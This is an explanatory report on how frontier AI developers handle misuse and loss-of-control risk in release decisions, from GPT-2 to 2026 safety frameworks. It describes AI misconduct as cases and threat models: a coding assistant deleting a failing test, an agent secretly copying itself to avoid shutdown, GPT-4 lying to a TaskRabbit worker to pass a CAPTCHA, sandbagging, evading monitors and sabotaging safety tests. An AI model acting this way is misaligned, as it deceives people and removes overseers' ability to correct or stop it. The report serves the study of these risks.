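# Misuse and loss of control in frontier AI developers' release decisions

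## Two kinds of danger and what a release decision can change

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Their release decision for each new model covers whether to make it available, to whom, when and with what limits. Since 2019, when OpenAI released the text generator GPT-2 in stages, developers have sometimes held a model back, limited it to selected users or blocked some of its uses. They give two kinds of reason: people might use the model to do great harm, or the model itself might act against the wishes of those in charge. These dangers call for different precautions because the harm starts with a user in the first case and with the model in the second.

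### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, and the model does what that person wants. For example, a fraudster might ask a chatbot for an email in the style of a well-known bank and send it to ten thousand people.

Misalignment means that a model's behaviour departs from what its developer or user intends. For example, a programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a program that fails a test, and the assistant deletes the test. This behaviour is misaligned, but the programmer can restore the test and has not lost control of the assistant.

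Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot easily correct or stop it. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent (a model that can use tools and carry out many steps on its own) to keep its website online. The owner switches the agent off, then discovers that it had opened a second account with the hosting company, where a copy is still running and spending the shop's money.

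The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three classes. Malicious use includes scams, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include loss of control as well as ordinary unreliability, such as invented facts. Systemic risks, such as effects on employment, come from the adoption of AI across society. The report defines loss of control as a system operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This is a higher bar than in the shop example. The report names three conditions for loss of control: the system has sufficient capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and people deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. A release decision mainly affects the opportunity, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems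 are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do.

Misalignment is one possible cause of loss of control. It can arise when developers reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that they were right, without making them right more often. Misalignment can also arise when a model draws the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Misuse could also lead to loss of control if a person ordered a system to escape oversight, even with no misalignment between the model and that person. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption.

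Some developers make a similar distinction in their safety frameworks, which link levels of dangerous capability (capability thresholds) to required safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, noted in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that some frameworks separate intentional misuse from inadvertent risks that arise from a model's capabilities. The Forum's later guidance, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), distinguishes deliberate misuse from unintentional hazards. The unintended category is broader than loss of control because it also includes accidents that someone could halt at once.

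Other sources use the terms less consistently. *The Shadow Self* (2026) defines loss of control as any case where an agent acts outside the set of ethical actions, and treats misuse, malfunction and misalignment as subtypes. By that definition, the fraudulent bank email is a loss of control, even though a person directed every step. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) observes that "loss of control" already appears in a California law, Senate Bill 53, and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but that policymakers still lack a shared, actionable understanding of the term.

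A model's ability to find flaws in software can contribute to both misuse and loss of control. The Frontier Model Forum calls such capabilities dual-use because a bank's security team can use them to find and repair the same flaw that a thief would exploit. The risk of misuse therefore depends on who the user is. These capabilities were already considerable in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that in a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. Developers also depend on software to contain a model, including the barriers around a test environment, the limits on an account and the program that monitors for bad behaviour. This software has flaws too, so a model that can break into a bank on request may also be able to escape its own test environment without being asked.

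### The stages of a model's life

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or cutting it off from the internet. The available safeguards depend on how widely the developer has made the model available beyond the computers used to train it. The stages below can overlap, and a developer may stop at any of them.

| Stage | How misuse can arise | How loss of control can arise | Main safeguards |
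|---|---|---|---|
| Training | An insider or thief tampers with the model or steals it | The model practises tasks on computers and acts outside the practice environment | Filtering the training data, isolation, monitoring, pausing a run |
| Testing | A tester abuses access | A model equipped with hacking tools gets out of the test | Sealed test environments, limits on network access |
| Internal deployment | An employee abuses access | Agents with staff-like permissions alter code, training or monitoring | Narrow permissions, monitoring of actions, human approval |
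| Trusted access | An impostor or disloyal insider passes the vetting | Agents act inside the systems of vetted customers | Vetting, usage monitoring, gradual widening of access |
| Public access | Any user may try | Agents act for very many customers | Refusal training, filters, account bans, limits on tools |
| Published weights | Anyone with a copy may try, out of the developer's sight | Agents run where the developer cannot stop them | Chiefly steps taken before publication, such as filtering data |

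During training, outsiders can misuse a model only if they steal it or tamper with it. But the model itself may already be acting, because developers now use reinforcement learning, which lets models attempt tasks in computer environments and rewards success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. The company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its research environments and extend monitoring. The current version of its framework, in force since April 2025, has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Models at Critical require safeguards during development too.

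Testing can itself be hazardous. The Frontier Model Forum explains that developers often test a model's cyber abilities before adding any safety measures, to learn the most it can do. A sealed environment, or sandbox, then has to prevent the harm that refusals would later help prevent. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had reached external systems during internal cyber testing. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, had judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control in their strict sense. The OpenAI incident happened before any release, although it does not meet that definition.

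Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, whether or not the model is ever released to the public. Few people can misuse the model because few have access, but it may have wider permissions than any customer would grant. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that if companies hand AI research over to a misaligned agent, it could use its position as an insider to influence the training of its successors, or sabotage the tests meant to reveal that a successor is misaligned. There is direct evidence for the more modest point that internal use can reveal failures that earlier tests missed, which OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) after limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. An agent that works for hours meets more obstacles than a chatbot that answers once, so it has more opportunities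 for unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited use.

Trusted access gives vetted users a model, or some of a model's abilities, that the public does not get. Anthropic took this kind of approach in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Vetting reduces the number of people who could misuse a model, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that people can forge credentials or change employers, and that legitimate organisations have disloyal insiders. Small organisations may also fail to meet the requirements and go without a useful tool.

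With public access, the developer can no longer choose each user and must catch harmful requests as they arrive. Refusal training teaches the model to decline them. Separate programs called classifiers screen the model's inputs and outputs, and staff can close suspicious accounts. Determined users sometimes get around each of these safeguards, for instance by splitting a harmful task into pieces that look harmless. The developer can still change the model or withdraw it.

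That power ends when a developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its answers. Anyone can then run the model on their own machines, train it further to remove its refusals, and ignore every update. The developer cannot recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues note that filtering dangerous material from the training data can make such models harder to misuse, but that step comes long before the decision to publish.

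Harm can begin before a model is released, so a check just before launch comes too late to prevent some of it. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, risk assessment may take place throughout a model's life, including during development and after deployment. Much of the evidence appears in system cards and safety cases. A system card is the developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity, such as a training run or a launch, is safe enough to go ahead.

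### Two products

Two simple multiplications show what a change in access does to each danger.

**Misuse risk** = users with access × share who are malicious × chance that safeguards fail × harm per success

**Loss-of-control risk** = tasks the model carries out × rate of harmful unsanctioned action × chance it is not stopped × harm

Multiplying the factors makes sense because if one is near zero, the product is too. For example, a malicious user does no damage if the safeguards always stop them, and a misaligned agent does none if someone stops every bad action in time.

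Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a similar calculation in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They scored 13 frontier models on misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring, and multiplied the three scores. They then ran the models through 400 simulated cases, counting a failure only when a model both completed the harmful objective and escaped the monitor. The combined score correlated strongly with the average failure rate (0.84, where 1 is a perfect fit), and less strongly across individual models and scenarios (0.57). The researchers built each scenario from the same traits they scored, which makes a good fit easier to obtain than it would be in the outside world. The combined score is also an index for comparing models, and it doesn't include the number of tasks or the amount of harm, so it cannot show what happens when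 access changes.

Suppose a company cuts access from a million public users to fifty vetted organisations, while its own staff keep using the model as before. All the numbers are invented. Each organisation counts as one user, and each malicious user makes one attempt a year.

| Invented example | Users or tasks | Malicious share, or rate of harmful action | Chance that safeguards fail, or that nobody stops it | Harm each time | Expected harm per year |
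|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, public access | 1,000,000 users | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | $1 million | $5 million |
| Misuse, fifty organisations | 50 users | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | $1 million | $250 |
| Loss of control, internal work (before and after) | 10 million tasks | 1 in 100,000 | 2% | $1 million | $2 million |
| Loss of control, public's tasks | 100 million tasks | 1 in 10 million | 10% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
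| Loss of control, fifty organisations' tasks | 50,000 tasks | 1 in 10 million | 10% | $50,000 | $25 |

Misuse risk falls by a factor of 20,000. Loss-of-control risk falls by only about 2%, from $2.05 million to just over $2 million, because nearly all of it came from work inside the company. To reduce the rest, the company would have to make changes internally, by giving the model fewer tasks, narrowing its permissions or catching more of its bad actions. OpenAI designed its new monitoring to do the last of these. When OpenAI replayed a small set of internal situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

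The size of both effects depends on the table's assumptions. The table assumes that the public's tasks are mostly short questions, which can do little damage. If customers ran agents as powerful and as risky as the company's own, their 100 million tasks would add $20 million a year, and the restriction would remove about nine tenths of the total loss-of-control risk. The misuse figure is just as sensitive. If each of the fifty organisations had 200 staff with logins, the company removed the refusals so that security teams could do their work, and the malicious share stayed at 1 in 10,000, misuse risk would be $1 million a year, which is a fifth of the original figure and far more than $250.

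Nobody knows the true values. The Frontier Model Forum describes risk estimates for frontier AI as more qualitative than those in fields such as nuclear engineering, and says that where numbers exist, they often come from expert consultation rather than historical data. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use, so the rate of harmful action measured in the laboratory may be too low.

The factors can also be correlated, in which case multiplying their averages gives the wrong total. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten of the hundred malicious users in the public example are skilled. They beat the safeguards 41% of the time and do $9.1 million of harm when they succeed, while the other ninety succeed 1% of the time and do $100,000. Averaged over all hundred users, the failure rate is still 5% and the harm still $1 million, so multiplying the averages gives $5 million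 as before. Calculating the harm from each group separately and adding the results gives about $37 million. Loss of control has a similar problem, because a model that is better at harmful actions may also be better at hiding them. Copies of one model can also share a fault, so failures across ten million tasks can't be treated as independent.

Neither product includes benefits, such as the flaws defenders could repair if they had the model, and each describes one model at one time. A developer that must prepare safeguards before its next model exists has to estimate the factors from the capability trajectory, the expected path and speed of improvement in models' abilities.

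## 2019 to early 2023: from GPT-2's staged release to the first test for autonomy

OpenAI had almost no earlier cases to learn from when it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. If a user typed an opening, GPT-2 could continue it coherently for a page or more. But it was unreliable. On much-discussed topics such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

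### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four kinds of misuse: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abuse or fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). The company published a small version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

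OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2's results, but hoped that the staged release would limit how many organisations did so at first, giving the field time to discuss the implications. It called the decision an experiment and was unsure whether it was right. Later accounts are often blunter. In 2026, the Indian newspaper Mint compared GPT-2 with Claude Mythos and wrote that OpenAI had declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to be released", a phrase that does not appear in OpenAI's announcement.

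In May OpenAI named its approach staged release: it would publish larger versions one at a time and look for harm after each.

| Month in 2019 | Version published (parameters) | Evidence OpenAI cited |
|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million, later restated as 124 million | Its own samples, and a version that wrote product reviews to order |
| May | 345 million, later restated as 355 million | Many groups could already train a similar model |
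| August | 774 million, first given as 762 million | Readers found GPT-2's articles almost as credible as real ones; more than five groups had replicated the model |
| November | 1.5 billion | Only a small gain in credibility over the August version; no strong evidence of misuse |

Four institutions studied the larger models before their public release. Cornell University examined whether readers believed the models' text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it, the University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection. In the Cornell research, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. In the August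 post releasing the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

By November the Cornell team had credibility scores for text from three sizes of GPT-2. Readers rated the medium model's text 6.07 out of 10, the August model's 6.72 and the full model's 6.91. The August release had therefore already made public about three quarters of the gain from medium to full, and OpenAI gave this as a reason to release the rest. The reasoning is sound for credibility, but the scores don't measure other parts of the danger, such as how cheaply a spammer could produce a million messages.

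OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but judged this too low for the detector to work alone. If 1,000 of 100,000 posts on a website came from a model, a detector that was right 95% of the time on both kinds of post would flag 950 of the model's posts and 4,950 written by people, so five out of six flags would be wrong. At 99.9%, the low end of what OpenAI thought a working system would need, the wrong flags would fall to 99. Meanwhile, the Middlebury researchers had further trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts, and the copies produced propaganda for each ideology.

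OpenAI published the full model anyway. It had found online discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. This is weak evidence of safety, because a developer cannot see what people write with downloaded copies, and OpenAI conceded it could not know of every threat. It also could not tell whether the staging had prevented harm or whether GPT-2 was of little use to criminals. By then other groups had released larger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

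### Critics and copies

Some researchers called the original decision a sensible precaution and others called it a publicity stunt, MIT Technology Review reported that August. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai set out the case for publication but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model. An open letter in the online magazine The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, asked the company to publish. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, defended the decision. It argued that comparisons with Photoshop missed the point, because fake media had never been so easy to make and people relied more than ever on social media for the truth.

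In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University raised the most damaging objection, that delay protects people only while a model is hard to copy. The group then copied GPT-2 and put the weights of its own 1.5-billion-parameter version online before OpenAI had released the original.

OpenAI answered that it had been running an experiment in how to publish high-stakes research and had foreseen the copies. It could also point to some influence on others, as the company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted staged releases of their own. But this kind of coordination depends on every capable group joining in, and a group at Brown had not. Staging probably allowed some months of study, but it could do no more than that, since each step was irreversible and the last made the full model available to everyone.

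### GPT-3 behind an interface

OpenAI (2020) did not publish the weights of GPT-3, the much more capable successor to GPT-2. In June 2020 it offered access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends text to OpenAI's computers and receives the model's continuation, while the weights stay with the company. The service began as a private beta, which The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) described as free for two months.

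The company gave three reasons for selling access through an interface. Sales would pay for its research. The models were so large that few others could afford to run them, so an interface would make them available to smaller businesses. And the company could respond to misuse after release, because it could narrow or widen access at any time. Commercial and safety reasons both supported the decision, so it is impossible to say how much the safety argument influenced it.

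The interface gave OpenAI controls that it had lacked with GPT-2:

- It approved customers and uses. Before an application could go live, reviewers asked who its users would be, how risky and how open-ended it was, and how the customer would deal with misuse.
- It could ask for changes to the product, such as a person checking each output, filters, limits on length or topic, and active monitoring.
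- It could end access. Harassment, spam, intentional deception, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking a grassroots movement) were all grounds for this, and so were applications with too few safeguards against their own users.

The reviewers paid particular attention to open-ended applications. A website where anyone can generate unlimited text from any prompt is a much more obvious tool for spammers than a program that drafts replies for a shop assistant to check.

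There is later evidence that developers had real power to withdraw access. In a submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that this would have been impossible if the hackers had run the models on their own machines. OpenAI was right that it could not then have detected the hackers or cut off their access, but they could still look for another model, and OpenAI did not estimate how much harm it had prevented.

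In principle, the same controls would also help if a model misbehaved on its own, since a company that runs the only copies can switch them off. OpenAI did not give this as a reason in 2020. In its announcements of GPT-2 and GPT-3, it mentioned no test of whether either model could act independently.

### The test of GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, more than 50 outside experts looked for dangers, mostly forms of misuse. They found, for example, that the model could shorten research into unconventional weapons by several hours in some cases but was poor at writing programs to exploit software flaws.

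The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, examined whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explained in its system card that money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system might seek them even if nobody had told it to. ARC's testing team later became the independent organisation METR. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) at METR used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" to describe the ability to gain resources, make copies of oneself and cope with new obstacles.

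ARC connected early versions of GPT-4 to a simple program that ran the model's commands in a loop, returning each result so the model could choose its next step. The model could also reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this system, running on a rented server with a little money and an account for a language model, could earn more money, set up more copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down. It tested separate tasks, including installing an open-source language model on a new server, running a phishing attack on a particular person, and hiding its traces.

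The testers gave the model a good deal of help. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview about her team's work, Barnes explained that the model had no good way to use the internet, so a person acted as its browser and clicked where it asked. Sometimes the testers had the model produce several options and chose the best, or corrected facts it had made up. They did this because OpenAI had not enabled them to fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks), and they wanted to remove mistakes that fine-tuning would probably have fixed.

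In the best-known episode, the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, who asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason aloud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should invent an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could deceive a person in the course of a task, but weak evidence about what it would do unprompted, since the testers had chosen the task and a human was working the browser.

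ARC concluded that the versions it had tried were ineffective at replicating on their own. In one failure Barnes described, GPT-4 knew the steps of a phishing campaign but sent the email before building the fake website it was meant to link to.

The model fell short even though people repaired some of its errors, which makes the failure more convincing. But ARC never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better, and fine-tuning might have brought out abilities that prompting did not. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning. Later results make it unlikely that these limits hid a dangerous ability. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that in the company's own tests, the newer model completed some steps but succeeded in none of 100 trials of replication tasks. Those tasks differed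 from ARC's, though, and nobody had the results in March 2023.

ARC also measured capability almost exclusively. Barnes said her team asked whether a model could do harm if it tried, and planned later to do more work on whether it would try. She did not want to rely on a model's good behaviour in tests, since a model might behave well only because it had worked out it was being watched.

### Could the result have stopped the release?

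OpenAI received ARC's preliminary result before launching GPT-4 and could have delayed the release if ARC had found something alarming, but it had published no rule committing it to a delay over any particular result. Three months after the launch, an interviewer asked Barnes at what point an evaluator would tell a laboratory not to release a model. She replied that her team was still drafting the standards and was provisionally drawing the line at a model that could plausibly replicate itself if no human resisted.

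A failed test could not have undone the earlier exposure either, because GPT-4 had existed for months and OpenAI's staff and dozens of outsiders had already used it. Barnes wanted laboratories to pass a safety evaluation before they built a much larger model, because she thought internal use could be almost as risky as public use.

OpenAI's restrictions in these years appear to have been designed against misuse by users. Its announcements of GPT-2 and GPT-3 do not mention testing for loss of control. ARC tested GPT-4 for it, but the system card does not link any limit on the model to ARC's work. OpenAI called autonomous replication a speculative risk that might become possible with sufficiently advanced systems.

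Many, but not all, of GPT-4's safeguards were aimed at people with bad intentions. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for disallowed content, reporting that it responded to them 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did, and warned, suspended or banned users who kept making them. But the refusals also covered advice on self-harm, where the person at risk is the user, and OpenAI separately trained the model to invent fewer facts, which addressed reliability rather than misuse. OpenAI also kept the model's size and training methods secret, citing competition and safety, a restriction that affected rival developers more than customers.

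OpenAI spent six months on safety work before the launch, partly because it also feared that a race between developers would lower safety standards. Forecasters it had recruited predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this pressure, but OpenAI did not wait. The fear of a race relates indirectly to loss of control, since hurried developers may skip the precautions that would prevent it. However, the timing of the launch did not depend on anything ARC found.

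OpenAI recommended a stricter principle for the future, that developers should have assurance of sufficient safety for models above a "safety critical threshold". It did not say where the threshold lay or who would decide that a model had crossed it. Developers first tried to answer these questions in the safety frameworks that followed.

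## 2023 to early 2026: written thresholds for each danger

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, six months after OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI published its first framework on 18 December 2023 and Google published its own on 17 May 2024, according to AGORA, a database of AI rules (*OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* and *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*). Other developers followed, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve such documents.

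### From a named harm to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure in detail. Biological weapons are a simple example.

1. OpenAI names a harm. It counts only severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks a capability closely if a route to such harm is plausible, tests can measure the capability, people could not have done the same with the tools of 2021, and the harm would be immediate or beyond remedy.
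2. It sets a capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background.
3. It tests the model. Automated tests come first, on a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI may then look for slower evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help. It treats every result as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to use the model.
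4. It chooses safeguards and measures how well they work.
5. It decides. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. Senior management can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI chooses safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models separately. It can argue that malicious users will fail because the model refuses reliably, monitors catch them in time, or only trustworthy people have access. To address misalignment, it can argue that the model cannot carry out harmful tasks alone, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that people and other AI systems oversee its actions, or that it lacks the permissions to do harm.

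OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

### Thresholds in five frameworks

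The first policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all covered autonomy, the danger that ARC had tested for in GPT-4. All three later changed how they treated it. Anthropic had planned to strengthen its safeguards if a model could replicate and adapt on its own. In October 2024 it concluded that the levels of this ability it had first considered did not justify stricter safeguards, and made the ability a checkpoint that prompts further tests instead. The thresholds for loss of control now mostly concern sabotage and the automation of AI research.

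Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026. The table gives Google DeepMind's thresholds as of September 2025, and the 2025 frameworks of xAI and Meta.

| Developer | Misuse thresholds | Loss-of-control thresholds | What a crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons; replacing a scarce expert in making new ones | AI with wide access that could plausibly commit sabotage; automated AI research | For weapons: filters, vetting for exemptions, security of the weights. For loss of control: risk reports, then internal logging and monitoring |
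| OpenAI | High and Critical in biology and chemistry, and in cybersecurity | High and Critical in AI self-improvement | High: security of the weights and, for biology and cyber, safeguards against misuse before release. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Automated AI research; reasoning and stealth that could undermine human control | Security of the weights, a safety case before release and, for AI research, before large-scale internal use |
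| xAI | Answering 1 in 20 or more restricted questions, such as those on weapons | Lying in at least half the cases of an honesty test | No deployment until the score falls below the limit |
| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks | None | High: no release, and access for a small research group only. Critical: a halt to development |

All five developers either have thresholds for biological weapons or limit their models' answers about them. Their policies differ more on other dangers. Anthropic's has no threshold for cyberattacks, and Meta's has none for loss of control. OpenAI's has thresholds for both cyberattacks and self-improvement.

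| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | With tools but no human help, the model finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and writes working attacks on them; or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal |
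| AI self-improvement | The model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | The model is a superhuman research scientist; or it produces a new generation of models in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a generation took about twenty weeks in 2024. A High rating for self-improvement requires only security controls, not a check on whether the model can be trusted with research. OpenAI reasoned that self-improvement might be starting to accelerate at the High level, and that the company would need to have made large investments in safety and security by then, before models reached the Critical level.

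The wording leaves much to judgement. Two careful testers could disagree about whether a target is "reasonably hardened", how many systems count as "many", or what help is "meaningful". METR's comparison shows that the frameworks have a common structure of capability thresholds, protection for the weights, limits on deployment and conditions for stopping. Their standards can still differ, so a model could be too dangerous to release under one framework and not be covered by another.

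Numbers can make a threshold clearer without making it strict. Under xAI's limit, a model that lied in 49% of cases on the honesty test would pass. The test measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, which is only a small part of what determines whether people could correct or stop it.

A model reaches Google DeepMind's first threshold for undermining human control when it understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that the company can't rule out serious subversion without further safeguards. The company initially proposed monitoring the model's written reasoning. This works only while the reasoning reveals what the model is doing, so Google DeepMind set a second threshold for models that could evade monitoring, and said the safeguards for those models still needed research.

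Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked capability levels" to its framework on 17 April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels prompt an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. The same update raised the security standard for misuse risks to guard against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups or other non-state attackers. Better security makes it harder for outsiders to steal and misuse a model, but it does much less to protect against a model that the company itself has given access to its systems.

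### Anthropic's conditional promises

Anthropic has changed its commitments more than the other developers have. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

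Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. In a close race where at least one competitor is careless, the policy leaves a pause to Anthropic's discretion, though the company says it would strongly consider one.

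The argument for this change is reasonable if a unilateral pause would give the lead to less careful developers. But the change also weakens the promise when commercial pressure is greatest. If a risk report relies heavily on competitors' behaviour to justify going ahead, it needs approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. This is a check on the decision, although both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

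The conditional promises therefore depend on a threshold that Anthropic has found hard to define. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if the rate of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly the main cause. For example, if developers ordinarily use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, the yearly gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

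In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is met only if progress speeds up or is about to. If AI only made up for a slowdown elsewhere, the threshold would not be met, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. In November, Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing Gizmodo, reported that Anthropic had told the US securities regulator to consider the threshold already met.

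### Why some dangers had no binding threshold

Several of the abilities most relevant to loss of control appear in OpenAI's framework only as "research categories". OpenAI commits to studying them but does not set a High or Critical level for them.

- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause a High-level harm such as a cyberattack, without human direction.
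- Sandbagging means performing differently in tests than in real use, for example by hiding an ability.
- Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers, colluding with monitoring models and planting weaknesses in safety software.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability that ARC had looked for in GPT-4.

OpenAI had previously grouped self-improvement, long-range autonomy and replication under "model autonomy". In 2025 it made self-improvement a tracked category because it had separate tests for it and saw a distinct danger in it, a rapid acceleration that would be hard to follow or reverse. It made the other two research categories because it judged that its accounts of how they could cause severe harm were not yet mature enough. More generally, it used research categories for capabilities it could not yet measure rigorously, or that cause no direct harm but could weaken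 the safeguards against other dangers.

There is a practical case for this, because a threshold without a good test could stop harmless models and miss dangerous ones. But a model that sandbags can also distort the results for biology and cybersecurity, so a weakness in this category could undermine the binding thresholds. OpenAI proposed using methods that overcome sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability. It also proposed requiring a safeguards report on misalignment for any model that was rated High or Critical in a tracked category and capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI listed these as "potential responses" and did not say what test result would show that a model had such autonomy.

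### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a stricter set of safeguards that it had never applied to a model before. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed this threshold, but decided that it could no longer rule it out. In one trial, people who drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with Opus 4 as with the internet alone. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under its ordinary safeguards.

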